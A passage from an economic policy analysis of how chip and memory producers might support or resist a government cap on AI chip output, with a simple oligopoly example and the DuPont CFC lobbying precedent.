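TSMC and the memory makers have sometimes chosen to expand slowly. In January 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that he was nervous about whether AI demand would last, because the company planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year and a mistake would be a disaster. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly told investors in late 2025 that they would avoid building too much.

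These companies worried about a glut, which a cap could help prevent. But they wanted to decide for themselves when to expand, and they have since sped up their expansion. A cap would take that decision away just when customers were offering long contracts that reduce the risk of expanding.

The three memory makers' silence about a cap is weak evidence of what they want. An executive who publicly praised lower output could give evidence to the buyers who are suing all three over an alleged conspiracy to restrict supply. If a government formally proposed a cap, the companies could lobby for it more safely and might reveal more of their views.

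### Caps that could win support

A producer is most likely to support a moderate cap on the part it makes, with free quotas based on past sales. It would also want the cap to rise with demand. The table shows how these preferences could divide the industry.

| Producer | Cap it might support | Cap it would probably oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory makers | A moderate limit on HBM, with free quotas for them | A limit on accelerators, with permits for designers |
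| TSMC | A limit on packaging that leaves room for factories it is already building | A freeze that also moves quotas to American factories |
| Nvidia | A limit on the number of chips, with quotas based on past sales and no limits on research | A freeze on total computing power |
| New chip designers | A limit with a large reserve for newcomers | Quotas based only on past sales |

No single cap would satisfy all producers, because a rule that gave the scarcity rent to one company would keep it from the others. Governments could split the permits between stages of production, but each company would then gain less and have less reason to campaign for the cap.

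Some companies would oppose almost any binding cap. Equipment makers, which fought much milder export controls, would lose sales even if chipmakers profited. Executives who are paid in shares might also oppose a cap that raised profits but ended growth.

A producer that expected to gain from a cap would still face powerful customers. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent 13 times as much on lobbying as Nvidia did in 2025, though their lobbying covered many subjects besides chips. Alphabet and Amazon might have conflicting interests, because they would hold permits for their own chips while paying more for Nvidia's.

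### Producers who want a different cap

Once a cap existed, the companies it enriched would have their own preference about its level. Suppose three equal rivals face a freeze at 60 chips, and demand has grown so that the price equals 180 minus the number of chips sold. The table shows how different limits would affect them.

| Limit | Chips sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 60 | 6,000 |
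| Joint monopoly output | 80 | 6,400 |
| No cap | 120 | 4,800 |

The rivals would press governments to raise the limit from 60 to 80, even if the extra chips were dangerous. If the danger later passed and governments wanted to abolish the cap, the same companies would fight to keep it at 80. Abolishing it would cost them 1,600 a year. Buyers would gain 4,000 a year, but three producers could organize more easily than thousands of small AI companies and their customers.

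DuPont lobbied both for and against restrictions. In 1990 it told Congress that the economy still needed HCFCs, which were substitutes for CFCs. The industry group it had helped found testified that the substitutes "can be used well into the next century," according to Multinational Monitor (1990). In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the end of CFCs, which would create demand for substitutes. DuPont could point to a public benefit in each case. Chipmakers could likewise defend an outdated cap by warning about superintelligence, or seek a looser one by citing medical research or competition with China.

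Governments might also come to depend on the money. After Nvidia and AMD agreed to share their revenue from China with the US government, Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that other companies might try to buy exemptions from security controls. Under a cap, a producer could offer a government a share of the profit from extra permits, and both would then gain from loosening the limit.

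Auctioning permits or taxing the gain would leave producers with less reason to defend a cap after it stopped being useful. An expiry date would force governments to review the cap, though it would also give opponents a regular chance to end one that was still needed. But auctions and taxes would remove the main reason producers might support a cap. Congress avoided this problem with CFCs, perhaps by accident, because it imposed the tax after the treaty had taken effect. Chipmakers that know this history may expect a later tax too, and put less value on a promise of free quotas.
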